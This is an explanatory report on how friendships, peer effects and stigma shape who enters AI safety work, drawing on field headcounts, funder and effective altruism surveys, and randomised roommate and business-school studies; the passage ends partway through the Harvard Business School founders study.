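# Friends, peers and social norms in recruitment to AI safety careers

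## Who works on AI safety, and by what steps do people enter the field?

AI safety is technical, policy and supporting work that aims to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Much of this work stems from concern about AI risk, the risk that advanced AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The field is young and small, and people often enter it after talking with a friend, a classmate or a colleague. For years, many AI researchers also risked ridicule if they raised the subject at work. Friendship and embarrassment may both have shaped who does this work today. To judge how much, one needs to know what the work is and how people come to do it.

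### The work and the employers

Some technical researchers study how a model computes its answers (interpretability). Others test models for dangerous abilities (evaluations) or design safeguards meant to hold even if a model works against its operators (AI control). Policy staff advise governments, draft rules and standards, and campaign. A third group handles grants, offices and payroll, and does field-building, which is the organised recruitment and training of people for the field. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and itself recruits for the field, lists typical field-building tasks in its guide *AI safety fieldbuilding*, including writing and teaching a curriculum, matching newcomers with mentors, managing researchers and planning events.

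Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have AI safety teams. Non-profits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research also do technical safety work, and some universities host research groups, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Governments have set up bodies like the UK's AI Security Institute. Much of the funding for the non-profits comes from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until late 2025.

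People disagree about which work counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that defining the field as all and only research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems fits poorly with how its researchers and organisations think and talk. For instance, someone who stops a hiring algorithm from discriminating against women is reducing harm from an AI system, but she may well describe her work as AI ethics, a neighbouring field focused on harms that AI already causes. Any count of people working in AI safety therefore depends on which definition is used.

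### How many people do it

In September 2025 the field had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers, roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. That estimate is based on a list of just over a hundred known organisations, with staff numbers taken from team pages, LinkedIn and published research, and a fair amount of guesswork where those sources were incomplete. 80,000 Hours likewise estimates that over a thousand people worked in the field in 2025, up from a few dozen in 2017.

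The method counts staff at organisations that a searcher can recognise as safety organisations. It misses professors who work on the problem under another label, as well as several Chinese groups. It may also count staff at broad research institutes who mostly study something else. It probably misses more people than it wrongly includes.

A newer count covers only four companies. In March 2026 Olson, in the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, tried to find out how many people at the leading AI companies work on safety. The companies declined to give figures, so she turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It found 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to Mint's reprint of the column, *Do AI companies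 care about safety as much as they claim to?* Glass.ai defined safety broadly, including security and the effects of chatbots on users' mental health. Even so, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the number was too low, though none provided a corrected figure.

Glass.ai found 119 people at Anthropic alone, while the September 2025 estimate has 40. Six months of hiring may explain part of the gap, but Glass.ai's wider definition probably explains more. According to 80,000 Hours, nearly 1,000 former students of BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, now have full-time jobs in the field. They would make up about nine-tenths of a field of 1,100 workers, which is hard to believe. Either the field is much larger than the 2025 estimate or the BlueDot figure includes jobs that the estimate leaves out.

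There is no census of the field, and the available counts support little more than a rough estimate of somewhat over a thousand people in 2025, on a narrow definition. Most people who might do this work have never met anyone who does, and in a field this small, a few circles of friends could make up a noticeable share.

### Where the early entrants came from

The oldest feeder community formed online. In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His essays drew readers to LessWrong, a forum for "rationalists", people who want to reason more accurately and debate how to do it. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, which Coefficient Giving funds, credits his writing with a large part in the field's origins. It reports that many prominent researchers say his essays or his Harry Potter fan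 fiction helped them decide to join.

Next came effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and argument to decide how to do the most good. Its members first became known for giving to charities that distribute malaria nets, but some concluded early that AI risk deserved the same attention. EA remains a small player in global health, but Transformer describes it as dominant in AI safety, partly because its members got there before most other donors. EA also reached people before they had chosen a job. Student groups at Oxford, Stanford, Harvard and elsewhere ran reading groups and retreats, some on EA in general and some on AI safety alone. MATS, now a leading fellowship that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, began as a part-time project of Stanford students.

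Machine learning departments were slower to take up AI safety. Stuart Russell, a well-known computer scientist, founded the Berkeley centre in 2016, but David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics regarded the subject as "very fringe". AI companies offered another way into the field. DeepMind was already giving some researchers time and resources to work on safety in the early 2010s, and as the companies grew, engineers could move into safety work from other jobs in the same company.

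*A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), a history built on a table of 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, gives a rough picture of how the field has changed. Philosophical foundations and strategy make up 67% of the events in the years to 2013 and 6% in 2024–2026, while technical work rises to about 60%. Government bodies, absent at the start, account for 24% of events in the latest period, and industry accounts for 26%. The early percentages rest on only nine events, and the compiler covered recent years in far more detail, so the direction of change is more reliable than the exact figures. In 2010, newcomers were likely to encounter AI safety as a philosophical argument on a forum, but by 2026 they could encounter it through a job advertisement.

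These communities overlapped from the start. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a paper on how the field produces and spreads its ideas, describes them as merging into a single "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of arriving at knowledge. Its members read the same forums, take the same career advice and enter the same prize competitions. Transformer suggests that it would be hard to find a safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area without close friends or partners elsewhere in the field. That is a journalist's impression of one region, but it suggests that a friend's influence may be hard to isolate, because people often encounter friends, forums and student groups together.

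### Five steps, and what a friend can do at each

Entering the field can be divided into five steps: hearing of AI risk, taking it seriously, considering a career, getting training, and getting a job. The invented case of Ruth shows why this division is useful. She is thirty-one, tests software for an insurance company in Leeds, and sees her old flatmate Dan most weekends.

This section describes some real careers alongside hers. For *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Asya asked people in the field how they had entered it. She is a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, her team funds many of the programmes involved, and she chose people whose work she rates highly. The AI model Claude summarised their accounts. They were all speaking in hindsight, and all had stayed in the field. Their accounts can show that a certain kind of help occurs, but not how often, or whether they would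 have entered the field without it.

**Hearing of AI risk.** Over dinner, Dan mentions to Ruth an article about AI systems slipping out of human control. Ruth could easily have read the article herself, but she is less likely to come across the fact that people work on the problem for a living. Max, one of the people in Asya's collection, decided at school that human-level AI was coming in his lifetime and that somebody ought to make sure it went well, but he had no idea that anyone was working on it.

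**Taking it seriously.** Ruth associates AI safety with films about robots. But her friend Dan is worried about it, and he has credibility with her because he once talked her out of a terrible mortgage. The argument is no better than it was in the article, but Ruth now has a reason to hear it out and someone to discuss her objections with. Catherine, another of the interviewees, found career advice by searching the internet before university, but became interested in AI safety after arguing about it with friends at Oxford.

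**Considering a career.** A person can worry about AI for years while working in an unrelated job, such as testing insurance software. Someone gave Marius a book on superintelligence in his first week at university, in 2015. He studied for years to prepare for safety research and began doing it on the side in 2022. Ruth starts to consider a safety career when her friend Dan leaves his bank for a small safety organisation. She now knows what such a job pays, that someone without a doctorate can get one, and that at least one of her friends won't find it odd if she follows.

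**Getting training.** Ruth signs up for an evening course. In the third week, with a release due at work, she would have dropped it if Dan hadn't started coming round on Tuesdays to go through the reading with her. At this stage he helps by keeping her company, which would matter little if she found it easy to study alone. Adam joined a reading group at Harvard, thought the people in it "extremely cool" and made most of his close friends there. He went on to a fellowship and then to Redwood Research.

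**Getting a job.** There are many training places relative to the number of jobs. 80,000 Hours reports an estimate by two field-building organisations, Kairos and Constellation, that about 2,000 research fellows will train in 2026, nearly twice the 2025 estimate of the whole workforce. Some vacancies draw hundreds of applicants. Dan has twice met Amira, who runs a team that builds tests for AI models, and he writes to tell her that Ruth is careful and finishes things. His introduction gets Ruth's application a proper reading, though it doesn't get her the job. Employers also have reasons to like personal introductions. Alex Altair, who recently vetted applicants for a research team, told Transformer that vetting is "just so much easier" with someone he already knows.

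Max had several such introductions in a row. A contact put him in touch with the organisers of a retreat. At the retreat, Tao Lin offered him a post as teaching assistant on a machine learning course at Redwood, with three weeks to learn the material. The course led to an internship, during which he got to know Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who later offered him a job. He might still have entered the field another way if he hadn't met one of these people, since he was already convinced before he met them.

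So the claim "a friend brought me in" can mean at least four things, and a friend who was essential at one step may have played no part in the next. Ruth would probably have heard of AI risk even if Dan had disappeared before the first dinner, but if he had disappeared before the fifth step, she might still be working in insurance, despite being trained and willing.

### Ties, norms and look-alike friends

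Sociologists call a close relationship with frequent contact, like Ruth and Dan's, a strong tie, and an acquaintance with little contact, like Dan and Amira's, a weak tie. Both ties mattered to Ruth, but for different things. She probably wouldn't have changed her mind about the end of the world on the word of Amira, whom Dan had met twice.

Friends can also discourage. Suppose that before any of this, Ruth had mentioned the article to her team at lunch, and her manager had asked whether the robots were coming for the claims department. She had laughed along with the others and not brought it up again. A social norm is a shared belief about what people in a group do or approve of, and what they do may not match what they approve of. Ruth can see that nobody in her office talks about AI risk, but she has to guess whether they would approve of it. They might be silent because they look down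 on the subject, have no interest in it, or are as cautious as she is.

Stigma is the loss of standing that a person suffers, or expects to suffer, for holding a view or raising a subject. If Ruth believes that her manager would trust her judgement less for raising the subject, she may keep quiet and skip the evening course, even if he would not have cared.

Most of the difficulty comes from telling apart the last two concepts, peer effects and selection. A peer effect is a change in someone's behaviour caused by the people around her. Selection means that similar people seek one another out, so peers were already alike before they met. For example, Ruth and Dan became flatmates after meeting in a university debating society, where both liked unpopular arguments and both were good at maths. Ten years later, both work in AI safety. Dan may have caused Ruth's move, or the traits that made them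 friends may have led each of them there independently. An outside observer couldn't tell which happened. Ruth's own testimony doesn't settle the matter either, because she can't know what she would have done if the dinner had never taken place.

This raises the question of whether other people change who enters AI safety or mainly associate with those who would have entered anyway. It is also unclear whether fear of disapproval keeps out people who would otherwise have joined. On both questions, most of the evidence about AI safety itself comes from people in the field looking back, and those who dropped the subject after an awkward conversation rarely fill in the surveys.

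## How many people in the field say a friend or contact brought them in?

Nobody seems to have put this question to a representative sample of people who work on AI safety. The nearest evidence comes from two surveys by a large funder of the field and a longer series of surveys of effective altruists. Between a sixth and a little over a third of respondents first heard about the ideas through someone they knew, depending on the survey and how answers are counted. Nearly half of the effective altruists surveyed say personal contact was important in getting them involved. All these figures rely on respondents' memories, and nearly everyone who answered was still involved.

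### Four influences each

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, ran the two surveys that come closest to covering the field, in 2020 and 2023. Each time it questioned a few hundred people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. These risks include engineered pandemics as well as AI, but the respondents included employees of AI companies, staff of AI safety organisations and people early in their careers.

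In 2023 each respondent listed the four influences that had mattered most to their career path, without a list of options to choose from. Asya, the grantmaker who collected the career stories of Max, Marius and the others, gives "my partner" and "inherent curiosity" as examples of the answers. Sixty percent of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that her team was funding. University groups were named most often, by 82 of 329 people (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%), effective altruism conferences (12%) and Yudkowsky's writing (11%).

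The published table lists more than two dozen organisations, events, forums and authors, but it has no row for friends, partners or conversations. Perhaps few people listed them, or many did but each named a different person, so no single name was common enough for a row. The team was trying to evaluate its grants, so it may also have had little use for a category it can't fund. The individual answers remain private, so the survey closest to AI safety gives no figure for personal contacts.

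Some of those contacts are probably counted in other rows. Gabriel Wu, who works on alignment at OpenAI, credits the students in Harvard's AI safety group who picked him out and kept reminding him to apply for things. Anyone sorting that answer would file it under "university group", although he describes a few people taking an interest in him.

Wu's account is one of nine career stories that Asya published alongside the survey, and all nine include people among the main influences. Rachel Weinberg, who founded an AI conference called The Curve, says that friends got her into effective altruism at school. Aric Floyd, who presents videos about AI, emphasizes well-connected people who wrote to him personally and asked for his help. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had a careers call with 80,000 Hours, which put him in touch with people doing safety work. He already knew some of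 them but had never thought to contact them. Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, is the closest to an exception, because he ranks a university group first and a book second. Asya says she cherry-picked the nine to some extent, so their agreement proves little.

The 60% is uncertain too. Asya's team found respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations that recruit and train people for the field, and the respondents knew which funder was asking. Both probably raised the share who named a funded programme. Since each person could give only four answers, some may have left out a friend or partner to make room for a programme. The answers also mostly describe what happened between 2020 and 2022, and Asya thinks that people now more often come to AI safety without going through effective altruism first.

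### A friend, or the book the friend recommended?

Open Philanthropy surveyed 217 people in 2020. Rose (2021), in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, describes them as people doing "longtermist priority work" or interested in it. Longtermists want to improve the far future, many of them by preventing catastrophes such as those that AI might cause. The respondents told their "origin story" in a paragraph or two. They also said how they had first learned about effective altruism or related ideas, such as rationalism and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's writing on threats to humanity's survival. Their median age when they first came across these ideas was 20.

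Rose read every answer and sorted them in two ways. The looser rule counted a first exposure as personal if a friend, relative or other one-to-one contact played any part in it. Open Philanthropy reported that 79 of the 217, or 36%, met this rule. The stricter rule required the contact to be central to the experience, and around twenty fewer people met it, or roughly 26% of the total.

In Rose's example, a friend says you'd probably like *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction, and you love it and end up spending a lot of time on LessWrong. Under the strict rule, the book counts as what brought you in, not the friend. A friend who recommended Yudkowsky's essays didn't count either, nor did one who passed on the drowning-child thought experiment, which compares not giving to charity with walking past a child in a pond. Dan probably wouldn't have counted either.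 He only mentioned an article to Ruth over dinner, so the article would get the credit, even though he later did much more for her career than the article could.

Rose suspected that the strict rule was really about replaceability. Anybody could have recommended the book, but another book might not have worked. Rose also worried that the distinction was "ill-advised and inconsistent". That worry is fair, because coders would have to guess whether someone else would have made the same recommendation, and a paragraph of autobiography rarely contains enough information to do that. The loose count is easier to interpret and better measures how often another person was there at the start, though it can't show how often that person was needed.

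Even the loose count leaves out people who came in through a workshop, including those who made friends there, and respondents who gave too little detail for Rose to classify. Personal contact was the most common first exposure under the strict rule too. Hardly anyone shared a recruiter, and no name came up more than twice, so a few unusually persuasive people can't account for the result.

However, the question was about effective altruism and related areas. A respondent whose sister told her about malaria nets at nineteen, and who took up AI safety at twenty-five after reading a book, would be counted under personal contact. The survey therefore can't be used to work out the equivalent figure for AI risk.

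### Twelve per cent of the answers

Another part of the 2020 survey asked more directly about what had changed people's lives. Respondents listed everything since they were eleven that had increased the good they could expect to do, compared with people of similar ability and background. One prompt asked which people had mattered to them through direct contact, such as friends, colleagues or somebody they had talked to once. Respondents then chose the four most important items from their list.

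Open Philanthropy found that about 12% of respondents' 867 answers named a specific person. The summary in Rose, *Introduction & Takeaways*, gives roughly 30% of the credit to specific people, 40% to organisations, 15% to books and other content, and 10% to groups and forums. Its figure for people is higher because it uses the same answers but counts only the 38% that fitted one of those four categories.

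Much of what the 12% figure leaves out, such as a naturally open mind, has nothing to do with recruitment. But it also leaves out "conversations with EAs", where the respondent named nobody, and "supportive family". Both are personal influences, so the figure is too low for personal contact in the ordinary sense. The published categories don't show by how much.

The 12% is a share of answers, not of people. It comes to about a hundred answers from 217 respondents, or roughly one for every two. That could mean half the respondents named one person each or a quarter named two, so the figure doesn't show how common such help is. Some of the scoring was also odd. For instance, when someone listed career coaching from 80,000 Hours, Rose gave half the credit to the organisation and half to the coach.

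### Effective altruists since 2014

The largest body of evidence comes from the EA Survey, which is open to anyone involved in effective altruism, whether or not they have any connection to AI. Its organisers have asked since 2014 how people found the movement. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, personal contacts were the most common way people had heard of it (16.3%), ahead of 80,000 Hours (12.8%). About ten times as many people took part as in Open Philanthropy's survey that year.

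Open Philanthropy's strict figure was about ten points higher than the EA Survey's, perhaps partly because of how the question was asked. EA Survey respondents pick one source from a menu that includes both "personal contact" and "80,000 Hours", so anyone whose friend sent them to the 80,000 Hours website has to choose between the two. Open Philanthropy's respondents answered in their own words, and Rose could give each answer up to three tags. Open Philanthropy's respondents were also a different group of people, whom a funder had chosen for their promise.

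The 2024 edition appears to be the latest to have produced results. Ballan, in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, summarises an analysis of it based on roughly 1,850 respondents. The organisers asked about personal contact in three ways:

| Question in the 2024 edition | Personal contact | 80,000 Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Where did you first hear of effective altruism? (one answer) | 17.9% | 15.8% |
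| What was important for getting you involved? (any number of answers) | 45.0% | 59.2% |
| What most helped your ability to have an impact in the past year? (any number of answers) | 42.3% | 34.1% |

Friends and acquaintances come first in two rows and second in the other. 80,000 Hours does best where people can choose as many answers as they like. One likely reason is that a great many effective altruists have used its website at some point. Rethink Priorities noted in 2020 that a factor can score well because many people have encountered it or because it affects people strongly, and suggested that personal contact may have unusually strong effects. Two sources with the same percentage can therefore differ in how many people they reached and how much they influenced them.

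The share who first heard through a personal contact rose from about 15% in the early editions of the survey to about 22% in 2022, then fell to 17.9% in 2024. The share who said personal contact was important for getting involved stayed near 30% until 2020 and has since reached 45%. This may be partly because the movement grew, which made outsiders more likely to have a friend in it. Other sources also declined over the same period. LessWrong introduced 39.1% of respondents in the 2014 edition and introduces fewer than 10% today. Because respondents can choose only one source, a fall in one source's share raises the combined share of the others. The organisers also changed some of the options between editions, such as by merging "friend" into "personal contact", so small changes in the figures mean little.

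It is uncertain how far any of this applies to AI safety. Many effective altruists work on animal welfare or global poverty, or have an ordinary job and give money away, and plenty of people in AI safety have never belonged to the movement. There is some overlap, since every researcher interviewed for *How to become an AI safety researcher* at least knew of effective altruism or the rationalists, and most were active in one or the other. But people who arrived through a job at an AI company or a government department could have quite different stories, and the EA Survey would miss most of them.

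### Women, newcomers and the deeply involved

In 2024, 60.9% of highly engaged respondents said personal contact had been important for getting involved, compared with 26.5% of the less engaged. This may be because people who come in through friends go further, but the highly engaged have also had more chances to meet people. The survey's description of "considerable" engagement includes going to a conference, applying for career coaching and organising a meetup, which are hard to do without making contacts.

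The "first heard" question offers a partial check, because people hear of a movement before they become engaged in it. A personal contact had introduced 19.9% of the highly engaged and 15.6% of the less engaged, a gap of about four points instead of thirty-four. So most of the larger gap must come from contacts that people made after they had heard of the movement. The survey can't show whether those contacts drew them in further or whether people who were going to get involved anyway made friends along the way.

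Personal contact was important for 52.2% of women and 43.3% of men. About a quarter of women first heard of effective altruism that way, compared with 15.2% of men, which was the largest gender difference in where people first heard of the movement. Men were more likely to have come through podcasts and blogs, including LessWrong. Rethink Priorities had already found in 2020 that a much larger proportion of non-male respondents first heard of effective altruism through a personal contact, so the difference is unlikely to be limited to one edition of the survey.

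Differences by ethnicity were clearer for other routes. 80,000 Hours introduced 22.4% of non-White respondents to the movement and 13.4% of White respondents. Local or university groups also introduced a larger share of non-White respondents. White respondents were more likely to say that personal contact had helped them have an impact in the past year (45.4% versus 35.9%). The analysts made many such comparisons and warn that some would fail a stricter statistical test.

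### Prompts and second thoughts

People name different influences when they are given a list to choose from. Besides answering an open question about their lives, respondents to Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey rated 34 named organisations, works and meeting places, then picked the three that had helped them most. Open Philanthropy itself came first or second on the measures that used this list, but thirteenth or fifteenth when people answered without one. Local and student groups rose from fourth or seventh place with the list to first or joint first without it.

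Some respondents also contradicted themselves. Rose looked closely at 50 respondents and found that about a fifth had named an organisation, work or meeting place as one of the four most important things in their lives, but later chose something outside those four over it. Rose's explanation is that people were filling in very long web forms. Some may have answered the easier question of whether they liked an organisation, and others may have needed the list to jog their memory.

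Friends weren't on the list of 34, so they could appear only where people answered in their own words. Only one of the four measures of impact allows a clean comparison between individuals and organisations. The survey was about organisations, which also made respondents less likely to mention a friend or flatmate. They knew that a funder of effective altruism was asking, which may have made them think of its programmes first.

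Suppose Ruth had filled in all these forms. She might name the article when asked where she first heard of AI risk. She would tick Dan, the evening course and half a dozen websites on a list of things that were important. If she could list only four, Dan would surely be one, and Amira might be another for reading the application. Dan's share of her answers would range from nothing to a quarter or more, even though her history is the same each time.

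### Who gets invited to answer

Open Philanthropy sent most of its 2020 survey invitations to people it or its advisers knew and roughly judged to have especially valuable careers ahead. It preferred fairly recent entrants because it wanted to learn how people were being recruited at the time. But the advisers needed a few years to get to know people well enough to suggest them, so the survey also includes few of the newest arrivals. Rose thinks most of the influences in the survey date from 2015 to 2018.

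This way of choosing people probably makes 36% an overestimate of the share of the whole field who came in through a contact. Advisers could only nominate people they had heard of, so someone with friends all over the field was much more likely to be invited than a researcher who had learned about AI risk from a paper, worked alone in a university department and had never been to a conference. Open Philanthropy expected that it had missed many people doing valuable work, including some its advisers didn't know.

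The funder's choice to weight responses matters less. Rose weighted each respondent by the funder's best guess at how much good that person's career would do, and published some results both with and without the weights. OpenAI rises a good deal in the weighted results, because its employees tended to have high weights and to speak well of their employer, but the share of answers that named specific people barely changes. So the people the funder rated most highly were about as likely as the rest to credit an individual.

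The EA Survey is open to anyone, which introduces a different bias. Organisations circulate it to their own followers, who are more likely to mention the organisation that sent them. Excluding respondents who reached the survey through 80,000 Hours lowers that organisation's share of first introductions in 2024 from 15.8% to 11.5%. Friends don't promote the survey through mailing lists, so if anything the method understates personal contact relative to organisations.

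Neither approach reaches people who turned away from AI safety. Rose calls the 2020 results "primarily data about success stories", with very little about people who started and then left, or who might have started under other conditions. In *Empirical data on how teenagers hear about EA*, Leaf writes that the EA Survey likewise covers active members well but people at earlier stages badly. A friend who made AI safety sound ridiculous therefore has almost no chance of being mentioned, unlike one who made it sound exciting, because the person who listened probably never received a questionnaire.

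### Asking the entrants themselves

Training programmes are well placed to ask people who brought them into AI safety, because they meet them just as they enter the field, but what the programmes have published is mostly about the programmes themselves. When MATS asked its alumni what they had got out of the fellowship, 82% said their peers were the most valuable part or a significant part of it. 72% said the same of mentorship, which is the main thing MATS sets out to provide. One former fellow told MATS that they now knew more people in the field and expected this to steer big life decisions towards AI safety. These answers concern people the fellows met on the programme, after deciding to apply.

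The winter 2023–24 fellows also told MATS what they would have done that winter without a place. About a quarter said independent alignment research without a mentor, and 13% said such research with one. Those fellows had already decided to work on AI safety, possibly because of a friend, but the published summary doesn't give a figure for that. The median fellow gained five new professional connections and five potential collaborators. These connections may help with the last of the five steps, getting a job, but they can't explain how the fellow first heard of the field.

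Other organisations have asked different questions. BlueDot Impact has counted how many of its former students now work on AI safety. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025), written for 80,000 Hours, reports what 38 people who run organisations said in a survey about the staff they want to hire.

A programme could get a better figure than any of these by asking every applicant, including those it turns down, how they first heard of AI risk and who, if anyone, suggested they apply. It should ask these as two separate questions. Catherine found 80,000 Hours on her own but applied for her first fellowship because someone in her student group told her to.

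## Do friends change career choices, or do similar people become friends?

Even if every training programme asked its applicants who had suggested they apply, and everyone answered truthfully, the programmes would learn how many entrants had a friend in the field but not how many would have entered without one. Economists and sociologists have met the same problem in research on students, inventors and business founders. Their most convincing studies use chance to avoid this problem, for instance by following students whose university picked their roommates at random. In these studies, peers changed some choices and had no detectable effect on others, and at one business school they seem to have discouraged people.

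### A thousand students

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 students, 200 already care about AI and 800 do not. Students who care about AI go to talks about it and meet others who care, so 120 of the 200 have a friend in the field, compared with 80 of the 800. Friends have no influence on anyone in this example. Ten percent of the students who care about AI enter the field whether or not they have a friend in it, as do 1% of the rest.

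| Students | Number | Entrants | Entry rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend in the field, cares about AI | 120 | 12 | 10% |
| Friend in the field, does not care | 80 | 0.8 | 1% |
| **Everyone with a friend in the field** | **200** | **12.8** | **6.4%** |
| No friend in the field, cares about AI | 80 | 8 | 10% |
| No friend in the field, does not care | 720 | 7.2 | 1% |
| **Everyone without a friend in the field** | **800** | **15.2** | **1.9%** |

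Students with a friend in the field make up 20% of all the students but 46% of the 28 entrants. They enter at more than three times the rate of the others, even though their friends have no effect on their choices. The 46% happens to be close to the 45% of effective altruists who said in 2024 that personal contact had been important in getting them involved.

Suppose instead that all 1,000 students start out equally interested, and that having a friend in the field raises the chance of entering from 1.9% to 6.4%. Again 28 people enter, and 46% of them have a friend in the field. But if nobody had such a friend, only 19 would enter. A survey of the 28 entrants would give the same result in both cases, although friendship accounts for nine of them in this case and none in the first.

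Friends could even be discouraging people from entering AI safety. If friends put off a fifth of the concerned students in the table who would otherwise have entered, entry among students with a friend would fall from 6.4% to 5.2%, which is still nearly three times the rate among students without one.

A researcher who surveys only entrants can't calculate any of these rates, because she misses the about 187 students who had a friend in the field and did not enter. Surveying all 1,000 would help, but she would also need to know who cared about AI before making the friend. If she asked afterwards, she would count some people as already concerned when the friend had caused the concern.

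Researchers often try to separate these two explanations by recording as much as they can about people and comparing those who look alike. Lerner and Malmendier (2013), in *With a Little Help from My (Random) Friends*, warn that this can fail. They cite several cases in which an apparent peer effect vanished when people had not chosen their own peers, no matter how many traits the earlier analysis had adjusted for. For example, the economists Duflo and Saez first studied whether co-workers influence one another's decision to invest in a retirement account in a setting where people had chosen their workplaces. When they repeated the work as a randomised experiment, they found a much smaller effect, if any.

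### Who influenced whom?

Even without selection, influence can run in both directions between friends. Ruth says that Dan brought her into AI safety, but her objections over dinner may have made Dan take his own worry more seriously, and he may have left the bank partly for that reason. In a survey, each could truthfully name the other. A funder adding up the answers would count two people recruited by friends, and might conclude that finding another person like Dan would bring in another person like Ruth.

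The economist Charles Manski named this the reflection problem. Someone watching a person and their mirror image move together can't tell from the movements alone which one is causing the other. In *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, Manski (1993) showed that researchers must know beforehand who belongs to which group before they can infer from a group's average behaviour that it influences its members. That is already a problem in AI safety, because Ruth's group could be her old flatmates, her colleagues or the people she reads online.

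It also matters whether Ruth responded to what Dan did or to what he was like. If his change of job drew her in, a programme that recruits Dan may get Ruth too, and perhaps one of Ruth's friends after that. Economists call this an endogenous effect, and Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, gives it as one of two explanations for why people in the same group tend to behave alike. But if Ruth picked up Dan's taste for unpopular arguments, which he had long before he thought about AI, the effect is contextual, and recruiting Dan changes nothing for her.

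*The Doughboys Network*, a study of American First World War draftees, separates peers' influence on employment from the tendency of similar people to become friends. Each additional man from a veteran's old company who found work raised the veteran's own chance of having a job by 0.8 percentage points, and the comrades' employment mattered much more than their characteristics. This result concerns whether veterans had any job, so it doesn't show that they copied one another's occupations.

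Friends also live through the same events. Two flatmates who both took up AI safety in 2023 may each have been reacting to ChatGPT, and would have reacted the same way if they had never met. A talk at their university could have had the same effect on both.

Memory adds another bias. Ruth has probably told the story of the dinner many times since she changed jobs. Someone who had the same conversation and stayed in insurance has much less reason to remember it. Even a survey of both groups would therefore probably overstate how much friends influenced the people who entered the field.

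The entrants' stories can still help establish the order of events. Max says he met people in the field only after he was convinced, so they probably didn't persuade him.

### Shuffled housing forms

In 1993 Dartmouth College began assigning first-year students to rooms at random. Each student filled in a short form about smoking, music, late hours and tidiness. Staff sorted the forms into piles by sex and answers, shuffled each pile by hand and filled the rooms from the shuffled piles.

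Sacerdote's *Peer Effects with Random Assignment* (2001) followed 1,589 students from the classes of 1997 and 1998. He first checked whether roommates had resembled each other before they met. In some earlier classes, whose roommates were not assigned at random, a student's score on the maths entrance test predicted the roommate's score far better than chance. Once roommates were assigned at random, the scores were unrelated. A researcher studying the earlier classes could easily have concluded that roommates made each other better at maths.

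Students whose randomly assigned roommates got better grades still got slightly better grades themselves, by about 0.05 points on a four-point scale for a typical difference between roommates. Roommates can affect each other's work, so that figure alone is subject to the reflection problem. Sacerdote therefore also looked at school records from before the students met. Having a roommate whose earlier record was in the top quarter of the intake raised a student's average by about the same amount. The correlation between roommates' grades had disappeared by the final year.

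Joining a fraternity or sorority depended more on other people. About half of the students joined one, and a student whose roommate joined was about 8 percentage points more likely to do so. The rest of the dormitory seems to have mattered too, since a student's chance of joining was about 3 points higher when the share of dormmates who joined was 10 points higher. Sacerdote found that the dormitories with many joiners changed from year to year as new students moved in, which is evidence against the explanation that some buildings were simply livelier. Students were also more likely to join if their dormmates had drunk beer in high school, before any of them arrived at college.

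Roommates had no detectable effect on choice of major, the outcome closest to a career. About 10% of students majored in economics, and having a roommate who did so made no clear difference, though the margin of error includes an increase of about three percentage points. Both students chose a humanities subject in 13% of two-person rooms, compared with about 12% expected by chance.

These results apply only partly to AI safety. If 1% of the students had entered a small field, that would have been 16 people, too few to detect even a doubling caused by roommates. Most of the roommates also had no particular interest in getting anyone to study their subject. Only 16% of students kept any of the same roommates after the first year, so many of these pairs were probably never close. Sacerdote regards his estimates for grades as a lower bound on the influence of all of a student's peers.

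In a 2002 study, Sacerdote and a Dartmouth student, David Marmaros, went on to ask graduating students who had once had randomly assigned roommates how they had used their contacts to find jobs. Ioannides and Loury (2004) report in *Job Information Networks, Neighborhood Effects, and Inequality* that getting help from fraternity or sorority contacts was associated with getting a prestigious, well-paid job. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Smarter Living* (2002) links this finding to Sacerdote's earlier study and suggests that a roommate may affect a career through a fraternity.

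That link is weak because only roommates, not fraternity contacts, were assigned at random. Students whom fraternity members were keen to help may have been headed for good jobs anyway. Ioannides and Loury raise a similar doubt about other research on contacts and pay. Even if the contacts did produce the jobs, the average roommate got only about one student in twelve to join a fraternity.

*How Do Friendships Form?* (Marmaros and Sacerdote, 2006) used the volume of email between Dartmouth students and recent graduates to see who became friends. Living near each other and being of the same race mattered more than sharing interests, majors or family background. So college friends may be less alike in their interests than one would assume, which leaves more room for them to influence each other. But many friendships in AI safety begin in reading groups or at conferences, which people attend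 because of a shared interest, so selection is probably a bigger problem there than in a dormitory.

### Founders who seem to have put their classmates off

Harvard Business School puts each new student in a section of 80 to 95 people who take all their first-year classes together. A computer program assigns the students, partly at random, and balances the sections by sex, ethnicity, previous industry and other traits. It doesn't balance the number of students who have already founded a company. Founders made up about 5% of the average section, but some sections had none and others had twice that share.

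Lerner and Malmendier collected records on 5,897 students who graduated between 1997 and 2004. Among students who had never founded a company, those in sections with more founders were less likely to start one after graduating. When the share of founders was about three percentage points higher, the predicted share of other students starting a business fell from 3.9% to 2.9%.

The fall was in unsuccessful businesses. A business counted as successful if it went public, sold for more than $5 million, or reached either 50 employees or $5 million in annual revenue. Having more founders in the section had no clear effect on the number of successful businesses.

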